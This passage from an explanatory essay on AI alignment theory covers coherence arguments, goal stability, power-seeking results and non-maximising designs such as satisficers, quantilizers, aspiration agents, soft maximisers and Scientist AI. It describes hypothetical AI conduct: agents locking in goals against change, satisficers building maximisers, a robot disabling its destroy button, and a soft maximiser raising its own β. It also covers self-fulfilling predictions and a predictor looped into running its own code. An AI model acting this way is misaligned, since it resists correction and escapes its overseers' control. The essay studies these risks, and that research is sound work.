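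This gives the first claim some support, but Grace says nobody knows how strong the pressure is. Humans have existed for hundreds of thousands of years and still make inconsistent choices in the Allais puzzle. AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* (2021), Grace's summary for a research group, lists the conditions needed for the pressure to change an agent without outside help. The agent must be able to detect the inconsistency, which may be hard if its preferences are spread through its workings. The likely losses must be big enough to be worth its attention. It must respond by becoming more consistent, and it must be able to alter its own preferences. A commenter added that an agent may find it easier to block one money pump than to put all its preferences in order.

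Some agents face no pressure of this kind. An agent that values a red ball at fifteen blue balls on Tuesdays and ten on other days is perfectly consistent. An owner who would never trade more than thirteen blue balls for a red one may be annoyed by this and may rebuild the agent, but the owner's preferences would then be driving the change.

Shah and Grace ended up mostly agreeing. Shah accepted that an agent with weak or conflicting goals has some reason to become more strongly goal-directed, and both thought that a system with no goals at all probably faces no such pressure. Shah still did not see why an intelligent system must have even weak goals. He gave expert systems and the language model GPT-3 as examples where it was unclear whether the system cared about anything.

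### What would consistency be in a real machine?

Richard Ngo, another AI researcher, thought Grace had strengthened the wrong part of the argument. She had moved from behaviour to internal preferences without explaining what an internal preference is. In a footnote, she suggested that a preference might be whatever tends to produce actions favouring certain outcomes in a range of circumstances. That again defines preferences by behaviour, so Shah's objection applies again. Ngo said he could not call it false that agents have reason to become expected-utility maximisers, because he did not know what that claim meant for a real agent.

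He compared utility to the health points in a video game. A character dies when its points reach zero, and one could prove theorems about why more points are better. Real people also die if they take enough damage, but a surgeon who tried to build an artificial liver with as many health points as possible would learn nothing about cells or metabolism.

Another commenter, Daniel Kokotajlo, thought the comparison supported Grace. If somebody proved that the best way to sort emergency patients involved giving each a number of health points, he argued, medicine would have made real progress, even without a definition of damage. Ngo agreed that the number could help a doctor decide whom to treat first, but thought it would mislead someone designing a liver, just as utility would mislead someone designing an AI system.

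Ngo's objection is compatible with a pressure towards consistency, but it implies that the pressure is hard to measure. The gym example works because Grace stipulates the bot's preferences. To measure the pressure in a trained neural network, someone would first have to identify the network's preferences by a method that does not simply infer them from its behaviour.

### Why an agent might fix its own goals

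Self-modification offers a more specific mechanism. The argument is about agents whose goals drift over time or conflict with one another:

1. At any moment, the agent judges possible futures by the goals it has at that moment.
2. If it expects its goals to change, it expects its later self to work for something else, and so to achieve less of what it wants now.
3. Fixing its present goals is therefore a good plan by the standard of those goals, provided that it knows how to do so and the cost is low enough.
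4. The same reasoning applies at every later moment, with whatever goals the agent has by then.

Rob Bensinger, a writer on AI risk, concluded that an agent can want stable goals even if its own goals keep changing. Its temporary selves can all agree that one goal should be permanent, even though each would choose its own goal.

In an example from the same discussion, Alice turns into a werewolf at every full moon, and the werewolf wants quite different things. If human Alice gets the chance, she will chain the werewolf up or find a cure. If the werewolf gets the chance first, it may do the same to her. The winner would then be whichever goal is in control when the agent first becomes able to change itself, and that goal need not be the most reasonable or the most common one. If neither side can win outright, they may agree on a compromise and make it permanent, since both could prefer this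 to constantly undoing what the other does.

The argument works only if the agent regards its later goals as rivals, and people often do not. Many are glad to have changed their minds, and some look for experiences that will change them. Another participant in the discussion suggested that a learning system might want new values. For example, a person whose morality consists of rules such as "don't steal" has little to guide her when choosing between charities, so she may adopt a broader principle and adjust it until it stops conflicting with her older values. An agent like this would become less conflicted over time without locking in the goals it started with.

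### Would training produce a fixed goal?

In *why assume agis will optimize for fixed goals*, the blogger nostalgebraist asked why anyone expects training to produce a fixed goal. Discussions of AI risk often assume a structure that nostalgebraist calls a wrapper. The system has one final goal, which nothing inside the system can change, and an outermost loop decides which of the system's abilities to use, and when, based on that goal.

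The system succeeds at tasks because of its abilities. If it wins at chess, its chess routine explains the win, because the aim of maximising paperclips contains no advice on how to play. The same is true of broader abilities such as planning or working out what other people think. Humans have all of these and use them for many purposes, but their goals change, and no fixed goal directs everything else they do. Since humans overtook other apes without a wrapper, nostalgebraist saw no reason why a machine would need one.

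This question is separate from whether an agent's preferences are consistent. An agent could have consistent preferences on Monday and different but equally consistent ones on Tuesday. Money-pump arguments usually take the preferences as fixed and concern only whether they are consistent with each other.

Bensinger answered that goals may well start out unstable, but that some later process, such as further training or the agent modifying itself, then makes them steadier, because a system that keeps steering in one direction has more influence over the future. *In Defense of Wrapper-Minds* gives a more detailed mechanism. If training rewards success at one objective, any other goal will sometimes distract the system and lower its score. Training will then weaken each of these other goals in proportion to how much it distracts, until the system pursues the objective at the expense of everything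 else.

That mechanism depends on the distractions showing up in training. Training doesn't correct a goal that never lowers the score, so the system can keep it. A steady training objective also doesn't guarantee a steady goal in the trained system. Levine noted that such systems often fail to adopt their reward as a goal. A reviewer of nostalgebraist's post doubted that even extremely powerful systems are pulled much towards a fixed goal. The reviewer argued that what every AI system learns depends heavily on its training data, so one should distrust predictions that ignore the data. The reviewer added that the reasoning behind such predictions would also imply that humans are automatically strategic, which they are not.

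DragonGod, another pseudonymous writer, went further in *Contra "Strong Coherence"*. A system is strongly coherent in this sense if its decisions are well described as maximising the expected value of a single fixed utility function over states of the world. DragonGod argues that no animal works this way and that systems built by deep learning probably won't either. Drawing on an account of learning called shard theory, DragonGod treats values as influences on decisions that become active in particular situations and grow stronger with reward. Fear, play and friendship helped mammals to pass on their genes, but mammals now value them for their own sake. DragonGod takes this as evidence that selection for one objective tends to produce many separate values, but describes the case as low-confidence speculation.

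One commenter accepted most of this picture but still expected agents to become more consistent. They would learn to keep their values from interfering with each other, and they would resolve conflicts over things they cared about. But the commenter expected them to stop well before becoming maximisers in every part of life, because that would require changing themselves in ways their present values oppose. DragonGod made the point by asking readers whether they would take a pill that turned them into a maximiser of one simple utility function.

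Several commenters suggested that someone who refused the pill might still build a machine that had, in effect, taken it. This matters because the first claim is that capable systems will become *or build* consistent maximisers. DragonGod replied that people don't know how to design competent utility maximisers and can only search for capable systems through training. The commenters answered that this could change within a few years, and that one can always put a capable mind inside a loop that generates plans and scores them against a fixed goal. One of them admitted that such a loop would be inefficient and, for most goals, a very bad idea. Their answer makes it plausible that somebody could build such a machine, but whether anyone would depends on what its builders would gain over the alternatives.

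### How much power-seeking follows

People worry about goal-directed systems largely because power is useful for almost any goal. In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney (2025) works out how far expected-utility maximisation justifies this worry. He is sceptical of the argument that optimisation eliminates every other kind of agent, so he assumes a maximiser and asks what it would do.

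His agent moves through a tree of choices and chance events until it reaches a final outcome. Its utility function is drawn at random from a distribution that favours no outcome over another, leaves every function possible and gives complete indifference zero probability. One position gives the agent more power than another if it lets the agent bring about a larger set of lotteries over outcomes.

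Tarsney proves that a random agent is more likely to choose position A than position B if it could do everything from A that it could do from B, and more. If A extends the options in every direction, so that the agent can always shift a little more probability towards an outcome it likes, the agent will choose A with probability 1 and will even accept some small risk to get there. Survival roughly fits this description, since a surviving agent could usually get the same result as its own destruction by doing nothing.

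Real choices seldom look like that, because each option rules out something that another allows. Suppose there are four outcomes. In position A, the agent can choose one outcome to rule out, leaving the other three with a 1/3 chance each. In position B, it can choose one outcome and raise its chance to 1/2, leaving the other three with a 1/6 chance each.

| Agent | Expected utility of A | Expected utility of B |
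|---|---|---|
| Easy to please: three outcomes worth 1, one worth 0 | 1 | 5/6 |
| Hard to please: one outcome worth 1, three worth 0 | 1/3 | 1/2 |

The first agent wants protection from the one bad outcome, and the second wants the best chance of the one good outcome. Tarsney uses choices like this to prove that no complete ranking of positions by power can predict what a random agent will prefer, so an observer would have to know something about the agent's goals.

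If the pressure towards consistency is real but partial, the prediction weakens further. Tarsney's agents are certain that their utilities will never change and that they will go on maximising. An agent whose goals drift has less reason to gather power that its later self may use for something else, unless it can fix its goals first. Agents may also dislike power-seeking itself. Tarsney suggests that, if we know nothing about an agent, it is no more likely to dislike seeking power than to like it, so agents might still lean towards power on balance, but we couldn't be certain that any particular agent would. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) draws a similar lesson from the philosopher Dmitri Gallow, who argues that to show agents will seek power in a problematic way, we need more substantial assumptions about what they are like and what they want.

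The prediction is strongest for an agent with a good chance of near-absolute power, meaning the ability to bring about almost any outcome with near certainty. Having that power is close to the best available position under nearly every utility function, whether easy or hard to satisfy. Most maximisers would find it tempting unless their prospects were already excellent or the attempt required too great a sacrifice. In a world with many strong rivals, like the present human one, even the most powerful agents cannot expect to come close to such power. Seeking power there is risky and means giving up other things, such as a quiet private life, so Tarsney thinks we may learn little about what such agents will do from the fact that power is generally useful.

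## Designs that do not maximise, and whether they stay that way

Since most maximisers would have reason to seek near-absolute power, some researchers have tried to design capable systems that choose actions without maximising. These designs count against the first claim only if they are reflectively stable, meaning that a system able to rewrite itself or build a successor keeps its way of choosing. A system without this property could eventually turn itself into a maximiser or build one.

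Shah's construction would supply a function that each of these systems maximises. Jobst Heitzig, a researcher at the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research, answers that a system can be equivalent to a maximiser in theory without being one. His designs are meant to avoid searching for a maximum.

### One shopping trip

Suppose a household needs about five apples a week and sends a robot to get them. The robot's score counts only apples. The last column shows how many human shoppers out of 100 would choose each plan.

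| Plan | Expected apples | Human shoppers |
|---|---|---|
| Stay at home | 0 | 10 |
| Buy one pack | 3 | 30 |
| Buy two packs | 6 | 40 |
| Buy a crate | 20 | 19 |
| Spend the household's savings on apples | 5,000 | 1 |

A maximiser spends the savings, since the score ignores the lost money.

A satisficer accepts any plan that reaches a set level. The economist Herbert Simon introduced the idea in 1956. If the level is five apples, then two packs, the crate and the savings plan are all acceptable. The definition doesn't determine which one the robot picks. A robot that picks at random spends the savings one time in three.

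Jessica Taylor, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed the quantilizer in 2015. It starts from a distribution of actions that people trust, such as the shoppers' choices, ranks the actions by expected utility, and picks at random from the top fraction q. With q = 0.1, the top tenth consists of the one shopper who spends the savings and nine of those who buy a crate. The robot therefore buys a crate nine times in ten and otherwise spends the savings.

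If spending the savings costs the household $1,000 and the other plans do no hidden damage, the expected damage depends on q as follows:

| q | Chance of spending the savings | Expected damage |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (copies the shoppers) | 1% | $10 |
| 0.1 | 10% | $100 |
| 0.01 | 100% | $1,000 |

A quantilizer never makes an action more than 1/q times as likely as it was among the shoppers. If no action's damage is negative, the quantilizer's expected damage is therefore at most 1/q times theirs, even if nobody knows which actions do the damage. MIRI's *New paper* (2015), a summary of Taylor's work, adds that quantilizing is the best strategy among those that limit expected damage in this way.

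Carey (2019), in *When to use quantilization*, explains that the shoppers' habits are useful here because someone who writes a score may forget to penalise some failures, but should at least remember the mistakes they often make themselves. Carey is less confident about general, autonomous tasks, where one action might have enormous good or bad effects far in the future, so it is unrealistic to assume that hidden effects are only costs. Carey takes some comfort that simply imitating people would still be safe in theory.

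The bound also covers only one decision. If a disaster requires three unusual steps, and a person would take each with probability 1/100, a person would cause it with probability one in a million. A robot that quantilizes each step with q = 0.1 could take each with probability 1/10, which raises the chance of disaster to one in a thousand. Quantilizing whole plans instead avoids this compounding, and *Quantilal control for finite MDPs* gives an efficient algorithm for doing so when the world has finitely many states. Even so, *Quantilization*, a short reference entry, describes the quantilizer as more of a theoretical tool than a practical design.

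### Aiming for a target

Heitzig and his colleagues want to avoid utility functions altogether. They instead give an agent an aspiration, such as getting an average of exactly five apples, or an average between four and six. Getting 5,000 apples would meet a satisficer's minimum but would fail either aspiration.

None of the robot's plans yields five apples, so it can mix two of them. If it buys one pack with probability 1/3 and two packs with probability 2/3, it expects

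(1/3 × 3) + (2/3 × 6) = 5 apples.

On a longer task, the agent updates its target at each step. Suppose the robot wants an average of three apples and takes a bus that has a 2/3 chance of reaching the market before it closes. At the market it can buy three apples or six, so taking the bus gives it an average of between two and four, and its target is halfway between these limits. If it reaches the market, it sets a new target halfway between three and six, which is 4.5, and tosses a coin to choose between them. If it misses the market, it gets nothing. It therefore expects 2/3 × 4.5 = 3 apples. Heitzig and his colleagues proved that this method always meets a feasible target on average if the agent correctly predicts the consequences of its actions.

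However, an agent can meet a target average and still act in extreme ways. The robot could also stay at home 999 times in 1,000 and spend the savings once, since 1/1,000 × 5,000 = 5. Heitzig and his colleagues give an example with a much worse outcome, in which people ask an agent to restore the climate and measure its success by the average global temperature. The agent might choose at random between causing an ice age and runaway warming, with the odds set so that the expected temperature is right.

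The agent therefore needs further rules for choosing among the many ways to hit its target. The team suggests criteria that require little knowledge of human values, such as how much an action changes the world, how unusual it is and how much the agent leaves to chance. In the shopping example, these criteria would favour buying one or two packs.

### Why a satisficer might build a maximiser

In 2011 the AI safety researcher Stuart Armstrong argued that a satisficer able to modify itself would have an easy way to reach its target, which is to become a maximiser. Armstrong's *Satisficers want to become maximisers* rests on a simple comparison:

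expected utility if a maximiser of U exists ≥ expected utility if a satisficer for U exists.

A maximiser always takes the option with the highest expected utility, whereas a satisficer may settle for a lower one that meets its target. If a complicated plan would meet that target, so would creating a maximiser to find the plan, and this may be easier than the satisficer finding the plan itself. The exception is when other agents punish the system for being a maximiser.

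This allows a satisficer to build a maximiser, but does not always give it a reason to. If it already expects to reach its target, it can stay as it is. One of Armstrong's readers described a case where it does have a reason.

Sally, a satisficer on a game show, wants an expected nine paperclips. A coin toss comes first. If she loses, she gets eight paperclips. If she wins, the host offers her nine, and if she turns them down, she gets ten. As a satisficer, she knows she would accept the nine, so she expects

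(1/2 × 8) + (1/2 × 9) = 8.5 paperclips.

As a maximiser, she would hold out for ten and expect

(1/2 × 8) + (1/2 × 10) = 9.

She can reach her target by rewriting herself before the coin toss. She could also reach it by planning to refuse the nine and keeping to that plan, as the ice-cream agent could by stopping at chocolate. She would then act like a maximiser in this game without rewriting herself, so in neither case does her modest target restrain her behaviour.

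Armstrong's readers also disagreed about what a satisficer is. His version aims for an *expected* total of at least nine paperclips, so it would accept a minuscule chance of an astronomical number and probably end up with none. One reader suggested counting only the first nine paperclips, so that a huge prize could not make up for tiny odds. That agent would reject the gamble, but Armstrong pointed out that it is already a maximiser with a limit on its utility. Another reader proposed a function that gives 1 for between eight and eleven paperclips and 0 otherwise. An agent with this function would have good reason not to become a paperclip maximiser, but it would still maximise the function.

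Another worry was that the satisficer might build a separate machine to gather resources, which might keep gathering them after the satisficer had reached its target. Armstrong agreed that it would be very difficult to write a rule against creating a maximiser "or something similar".

### Do the other designs avoid this?

A quantilizer has some protection against handing its task to a maximiser, which may be a good way to satisfice but isn't necessarily a good way to quantilize. If one person in a million would do this, a robot with q = 0.1 will do it at most ten times as often, or once in 100,000 decisions on average. The protection depends on what the people it copies usually do. AI engineers regularly train systems to get as much reward as possible, so a quantilizer that copied them would be more likely to build such a system than one that copied shoppers.

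Heitzig tried to block another route from satisficing to maximising. As he understood an argument by Robert Miles, who makes videos about AI safety, a satisficer will try to maximise the probability of meeting its threshold. Suppose some apples might be rotten. Two packs give the robot a 97% chance of at least five good apples, the crate gives 99.9%, and 5,000 apples give a slightly higher chance still. A robot that maximises this probability will spend the savings on the 5,000, even though it only needs five.

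Heitzig replied that the household can specify an expected number of apples, or a success rate comfortably below 100%, instead of asking for the highest possible probability. If the household asks for 95%, the robot can usually buy two packs and sometimes fewer, and it gains nothing from making success more certain.

This answers Miles's argument but leaves a version of Armstrong's unanswered. The robot that stays at home 999 times in 1,000 could just as well build an apple-maximiser on the remaining occasion and still hit its target on average. Its additional safety criteria would have to rule this out. Heitzig and his colleagues acknowledged that an agent might outsource maximisation, but a rule against causing other agents to maximise was outside the scope of their project. They worked on the assumption that people write the agent's way of choosing directly into its code and that no learning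 process may change it. If that holds, the agent can't rewrite itself, but it could still build a separate maximiser.

### Satisficers and power

Alexander Turner, an AI alignment researcher, argued in 2021 that a satisficer would also tend to seek power. Suppose a robot can go left for a cherry, or right for a choice between an apple and a banana. It values one fruit at 10, another at 5 and the third at 1. It accepts any fruit worth at least 5, so it picks at random between the two that qualify.

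| Acceptable fruits | Chance of going left | Chance of going right |
|---|---|---|
| Cherry and apple | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Cherry and banana | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Apple and banana | 0 | 1 |

If all three cases are equally likely, the robot goes right two times in three, because going right gives it more options. Power also gives an agent more outcomes to choose from, so acceptable outcomes will usually require power.

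Turner concluded that the tendency comes from how easily changing an agent's utility function can direct it to a different outcome. Whether the agent looks for the very best outcome matters much less. His results cover any method of choosing that depends only on the options' expected utility, including minimising utility and preferring plans whose expected utility is closest to a set number. Aiming for a set level of expected utility is therefore not enough to avoid the tendency. Heitzig's agents might avoid it because they also compare actions by how unusual or disruptive they are.

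The results cover quantilizers only if the starting distribution gives every option the same weight. With equal weights in the shopping example, a robot with q = 0.2 would always spend the savings, because that plan would be the top fifth. A distribution based on human behaviour favours ordinary actions, and Turner suggested imitation as one way to avoid the tendency.

The argument is about agents that can steer towards an outcome they have chosen. In the video game Pac-Man, a player who chooses a final state at random and can steer towards it will usually have to survive the first level, whereas a player who presses random buttons soon dies. The argument also counts every rearrangement of a utility function equally, but designers do not pick goals at random. They could choose only goals that don't require power, but Turner thought relying on this would be risky, because much of the difficulty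 of alignment comes from not knowing what a stated goal will lead to.

Some critics conclude that avoiding maximisation misses the main problem. A machine that wants only a few trillion paperclips could still come into deadly conflict with people who would switch it off. Heitzig accepts that non-maximising agents can be dangerous and considers his approach necessary for safety but not sufficient. He also thinks the degree of danger matters, since people might survive an agent that turned a tenth of the world into paperclips.

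### Training an agent to aim for a target

In 2023 an intern supervised by Heitzig tried to train aspiration-based agents by adapting Q-learning, a method in which a program learns by trial and error how much reward to expect from each action.

The simplest version gave the agent a setting λ between 0 and 1. At 0 it took the action with the lowest expected reward, and at 1 the one with the highest. In a game where the agent repeatedly chose between slot machines, a setting of one half gave a reward about halfway between the lowest and highest possible. But when actions also affected what the agent could do next, the setting became hard to interpret. In one small example the expected total was 20λ², so a setting of one half gave 5, although half the maximum was 10. The designers could ensure that the agent was not maximising, but they couldn't tell in advance how close to the maximum it would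 come.

The agent is then given a target for its total reward. It can update the target by subtracting each reward as it arrives, but this can leave it with a target it can't reach. If it aims for 10 and a lucky first step brings 15, it needs −5 from the remaining steps, which may be impossible. In one example with a target of 10, half the runs ended at 15 and half at 10, so the average was 12.5 rather than 10.

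Passing the target forward, as in the bus example, should prevent this, but it worked worse in the early experiments. An aspiration-based agent has to know how much each action will bring, because it uses the highest and lowest estimates to set its next target, whereas an ordinary Q-learning agent only has to work out which action is best. In the slot-machine game, the agent's early estimates were too low, so it mistakenly maximised at the start of each round. It took the highest-paying actions to make sure of reaching its target, and overshot. Later in training it learned to avoid reward towards the end of the round, which brought its average back down.

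In a later version, the agent learned its upper and lower estimates separately. After a million steps, passing the target forward did as well as subtracting rewards in the slot-machine game and a simple boat race, but the agent still did poorly at crossing an empty grid. Heitzig then switched to agents that plan with a ready-made model of the world. His team said these worked much better. We can infer little from that result about systems that have to learn such a model. The team's approach also excludes systems in which a single large neural network learns both what the world is like and how to choose.

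### A return to soft maximisation

Heitzig's more recent work gives the agent an objective again. Heitzig and Potham (2025), in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, propose a robot that tries to increase people's ability to achieve whatever goals they might have. If a person can choose among k goals and be sure of achieving the chosen one, the robot counts log₂ k bits of power. Less reliable options count for less. Someone who can choose between two certain outcomes has one bit, while someone with four options that each succeed half the time has none, because the formula squares each probability before adding:

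log₂ (4 × (1/2)²) = log₂ 1 = 0.

The robot combines this measure across people and over time, with extra weight for those who have least power. It then chooses action a with probability proportional to

2^(β × Q(a)),

where Q(a) is the long-term human power it expects after a. The number β controls how strongly it maximises. If one action is a bit better than another, the robot is twice as likely to choose it when β = 1, and 1,024 times as likely when β = 10. As β grows without limit, the robot becomes a full maximiser.

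This is a significant change from Heitzig's earlier working hypothesis that nobody should allow an advanced AI system to maximise any function of the state of the world. The new objective is such a function, although the robot pursues it only softly. Heitzig and Potham (2026) explain in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* that choosing β means balancing two risks. If β is too low, the robot will more often take actions that it predicts will reduce people's power. If β is too high, the robot may choose actions that only seem to increase people's power, because the measure leaves something out or the robot's model of the world is wrong.

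The robot still acquires some of the drives that people fear in maximisers. In a simple model with a pause button and a destroy button, Heitzig and Potham find that the robot usually disables the destroy button, because destroying it would permanently deprive people of its help. It usually leaves the pause button working, but not if it expects people to use either button too often or if they depend too heavily on the robot. While helping people, it may also gain more power for itself than it gives them, for example by making discoveries that only it can understand.

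Armstrong's comparison seems to apply to β as well. Raising β would make a robot choose high-scoring actions more often, so the change would be an improvement by the robot's own measure. The reason to keep β low is that the measure may be wrong, which the robot can't detect using that measure. Suppose the robot rates raising β as one bit better than leaving it alone. With β = 1, it will raise β two times in three. After five opportunities, the chance that it has never done so is (1/3)⁵, or 1 in 243. Unless something else prevents the change, a soft maximiser that can adjust its own β is likely to become a harder one.

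### A predictor that does not act

In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) propose an AI that does not choose actions. Their Scientist AI combines a world model that generates theories to explain data with a system that answers questions by calculating probabilities from those theories. Asked about the savings plan, it would estimate how many apples the household would get and the household's chance of missing the rent, then leave the decision to someone else.

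The system could also act as a guardrail for an AI agent by estimating the probability that a proposed action will cause harm and blocking it if that probability is too high. It might block the savings plan, for example. The apple-maximiser would then buy the crate, because a guardrail limits an agent's actions without changing its goal.

A predictor has no target that building a maximiser would help it reach. But its answers can affect the world. An election forecast, for example, could influence how people vote. If training rewarded the system for being right in such cases, it might learn to make its predictions come true. Bengio and colleagues would therefore keep the training objective independent of the system's interactions with the world. The system could also answer as if it did not exist, or as if its answer had no effect. Bengio and colleagues expect that more computing power will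 bring the system closer to the single best solution of its training problem, making it safer and more accurate.

Even if all of this works, someone else could turn the predictor into part of a maximiser. They could use it to predict what each possible plan would achieve, carry out the plan with the best predicted outcome, and repeat. The combined system would have a goal even though the predictor had not changed. Heitzig and Potham suggest a milder combination, in which their soft maximiser could plan with a world model like the one in Scientist AI.

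## Does a powerful non-optimiser presuppose optimisation power?

A predictor that never acts can still become part of a maximiser if someone else builds it into one. Other non-maximising designs are vulnerable in a similar way, since rivals may want to change them or take their resources. Some people conclude that a non-optimiser could last among optimisers only if it had a great deal of optimisation power, which would make it an optimiser. They mostly argue this in conversations and comment threads.

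One such thread followed Heitzig's research agenda for building agents that do not optimise. A commenter, Yonatan Cale, replied that such an agent "still needs to be pretty freaking powerful", because a technique that only made AI systems weak would not solve the problem. Heitzig answered, "Non-maximizing does not imply weak." He expected a system that maximised an imperfect measure of human welfare to do poorly on real welfare, so a system that did not maximise might achieve more of it.

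Heitzig and Cale were partly using different definitions. Heitzig reserves "optimise" for searching for the maximum or minimum of a given function. Cale asked whether a paperclip maximiser that paused for one second in every hundred would count as a non-optimiser. It would not strictly be maximising, but its effect on anyone in its way would be almost the same.

Written out in steps, the argument is:

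1. Optimisers can gain by changing or displacing a system that holds resources.
2. To last, the system must therefore stay within a narrow range of states, such as running and still holding its resources, whatever they try.
3. Staying within a narrow range of states despite intelligent opposition is optimisation, if we define optimisation by outcomes as Flint does.
4. So a non-optimiser is either too weak to last or an optimiser in effect.

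### Steering without searching

Suppose a machine runs a town's water pumps from a fixed table of responses. If the mains supply fails, it switches to a battery. If someone logs in with an unknown key, it locks them out. The machine keeps the pumps running through many kinds of trouble without ever comparing possible futures. Like a tree, it is an optimiser in Flint's sense even though it does no searching, so the argument's conclusion is weaker than it sounds. Some researchers avoid the ambiguity by using "optimisation" only for a kind of computation in which a system stores a goal and a model of the world and searches for actions that further the goal, and the machine does none of these things.

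Finding a good table still probably took a lot of searching, by engineers or by a training process. The pseudonymous writer Gwern, in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, describes how the Go program AlphaGo first learned to predict human players' moves, then rose from professional to superhuman level by playing against itself. Once training has found a strong policy, the system's owners can stop training and keep using the policy. A system can therefore get its power from optimisation that ended before it met any rivals.

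The weakness of a fixed policy is that it covers only what the earlier search prepared it for. Gwern points out that data from routine use leaves large gaps, because human experts avoid the most catastrophic mistakes and so the data never includes them. Accidents find such gaps slowly, whereas rivals look for them. If the pump machine's table handles 99.9% of possible attacks, a single random attack gets through once in a thousand times. A rival that can try 1,000 different attacks, each with that chance of success, gets through with probability

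1 − 0.999^1,000 ≈ 0.63,

and with 5,000 attempts the probability is over 99%. Rivals can also choose where to strike, for example by rewriting the table itself.

Past optimisation is enough, then, when rivals are no more inventive than the process that produced the policy. If rivals are more inventive, either the machine or its engineers must keep improving the policy. Doing this itself would make the machine more like an ordinary optimiser.

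### Laws, allies and locks

Others may also do the defending. Suppose that, if the pump machine did nothing, it would keep its pumps in only 1 of 1,024 equally likely outcomes. If its table ensures that it always keeps them, it contributes 10 bits of optimisation power. Now suppose the police stop almost every attacker, so that the machine would keep its pumps in 1,023 of the 1,024 outcomes without doing anything. The most it can add is

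log₂ (1,024 ÷ 1,023) ≈ 0.0014 bits.

The pumps are just as safe as before, but nearly all the optimisation power belongs to the police.

A defence can also work by making an attack a bad bargain. *An artificially structured argument for expecting AGI ruin* supplies a reason to expect attacks: *An artificially structured argument for expecting AGI ruin* holds that humans are potential threats and use resources, so most goals would favour killing everyone if there were a "sufficiently cheap and reliable way" to do it. That condition matters for other targets too. If the pump machine's electricity is worth $1,000,000 to a rival, and an attack costs $50,000 and works half the time, the rival expects to gain

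(1/2 × $1,000,000) − $50,000 = $450,000.

Better locks might cut the chance of success to 1 in 25. The rival would then expect to lose $10,000 and, if it cares only about the money, would leave the machine alone. But if rivals learn to attack in the same way for $20,000, the attack becomes profitable again, and the machine needs even better locks.

Heitzig's agenda also relies on allies. Under his informal rules, non-optimising agents should stop other agents from optimising, and he planned to look for strategies by which non-optimisers could cooperate to punish optimisers.

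In the transcript *2025 10 20 conversation with plex* (SayIt, 2025), Audrey Tang, Taiwan's former digital minister, and an AI safety researcher known as plex disagreed mainly about whether this kind of protection can last. They considered Iain M. Banks's Culture novels, in which vastly superhuman Minds run spaceships and look after the people on board. Plex thought this arrangement could last because the other Minds would unite against any Mind that did something repulsive. Without such an alliance, the Minds that devoted the fewest resources to people would gradually win. A rule that every ship must carry 100,000 people would not help much, since each Mind would meet it with as few resources as possible.

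Tang hoped that people could make unbounded AI systems as unacceptable as Freon, a refrigerant that damaged the ozone layer. Plex replied that Freon had reasonably good, cheap substitutes and that nobody had ever held back a technology of comparable economic and strategic importance. Tang answered that the substitutes were not ready when governments agreed on a deadline in the Montreal Protocol, and that the deadline forced companies to develop them. Plex also expected cheating to be a problem, because hiding how far a system has moved towards unbounded optimisation is much easier than detecting it.

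The Freon case shows that states can protect something even when no single firm would gain from protecting it. It is weaker evidence about AI, because a firm that kept making Freon could not have used it to overpower the states enforcing the ban. In either case, a protected system can do without optimisation power itself, but someone still needs to have that power.

### Defending one thing

The pump machine could defend its pumps without trying to control anything else, such as who governs the town, what water costs or how many paperclips exist. It could also stop adding defences once attacking the pumps is no longer worthwhile, instead of trying to make their survival as certain as possible. Steering one variable into an acceptable range is a much more limited task than maximising a function of the whole world.

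However, the difference can shrink under competition. To keep its pumps against stronger rivals, the machine may need spare batteries, then money to replace them, then information about who is planning to attack. Plex argued more generally that agents can steer towards situations where they can steer better, so moderately powerful systems tend to make themselves highly powerful. Plex therefore considers staying within bounds unstable.

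This is a good reason to expect a machine's defences to grow when its rivals are growing, if it can choose to extend them. A machine with a fixed table cannot do so and may lose. If defending takes far fewer resources than attacking, even a machine that can extend its defences may never have to. A machine that gathers more batteries to protect its pumps is still not a maximiser if it stops when it has enough.

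### Tools that compete with agents

A system that nobody attacks could still lose its place to something that works better. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, proposed in 2011 that advanced AI could take the form of tools. His example was Google Maps, which scores possible routes and shows the best one, but leaves the driver to decide. Gwern argues that users of agents, which act on their own, will outcompete users of tools.

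Part of the case is that human approval slows decisions. If a person's approval takes half the time for each decision, a faster computer can at most double the speed of the whole process. In high-frequency trading, that limit would be a severe handicap. People may also stop adding anything useful. In "advanced chess", where humans play with the help of programs, grandmasters at first chose most of the moves and used the programs to catch blunders. By about 2007, Gwern writes, players increasingly won because their human opponents made mistakes, some as trivial as clicking on the wrong square.

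The rest of the case is that an agent can direct its own learning, by choosing which examples to study, how long to think about a problem and which experiment to try next. Suppose a robot arm has to learn to grip an object. A large collection of random arm movements would probably contain no successful grips, so a system that could only study the collection would have nothing to imitate. An agent can instead try its best guess, see how close it came and try again.

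Gwern also gives a short proof that agents can always match tools. An agent can choose only to answer questions, as a tool does, or act when acting would do better. The proof assumes that the agent has enough data to learn when to stop acting, and that it plans far enough ahead to benefit from its experiments. Laws and fear of rare disasters may delay the shift from tools to agents, but Gwern expects the pressure towards agents to remain. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, a page on the website of the AI-risk book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, makes a similar prediction, arguing that AI companies are building agents because their users want them, and that training systems to be more effective tends to make them more driven.

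Critics of Gwern's argument doubt that all this amounts to much autonomy. Many of the "actions" are choices within a computation, such as which part of an image to examine. One reader who had worked in high-frequency trading said the industry used some of the most autonomous AI systems anywhere but tightly restricted what they could do. Another critic expected tools and agents to specialise, with large predictive models doing most of the difficult thinking and agents calling on them when needed. A tool that agents find useful can last a long time even if it could never compete with them on its own.

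The comparison also has little bearing on Heitzig's designs. His agents can act and correct their course without waiting for a person's approval. They differ from maximisers in what they aim for, whereas Gwern's examples mostly compare systems that can act with systems that cannot. At most, those examples suggest that competition will favour steering. Whether it also favours maximising depends on how much a competitor gains from going beyond a good enough result.

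### Optimised plans without an agent

The pseudonymous writer Veedrac argues that the danger comes from optimality rather than from a system being an agent. *Optimality is the tiger, and agents are its teeth* describes a hypothetical text predictor that is very capable but has no wants, no memory and only about ten seconds' worth of thought at a time. A user asks for a good way to get a lot of paperclips by tomorrow, and the predictor suggests buying them online. The user then asks for a better way, and it writes a short program that prompts the predictor for a list of ideas and for code to carry out each one, then runs the code.

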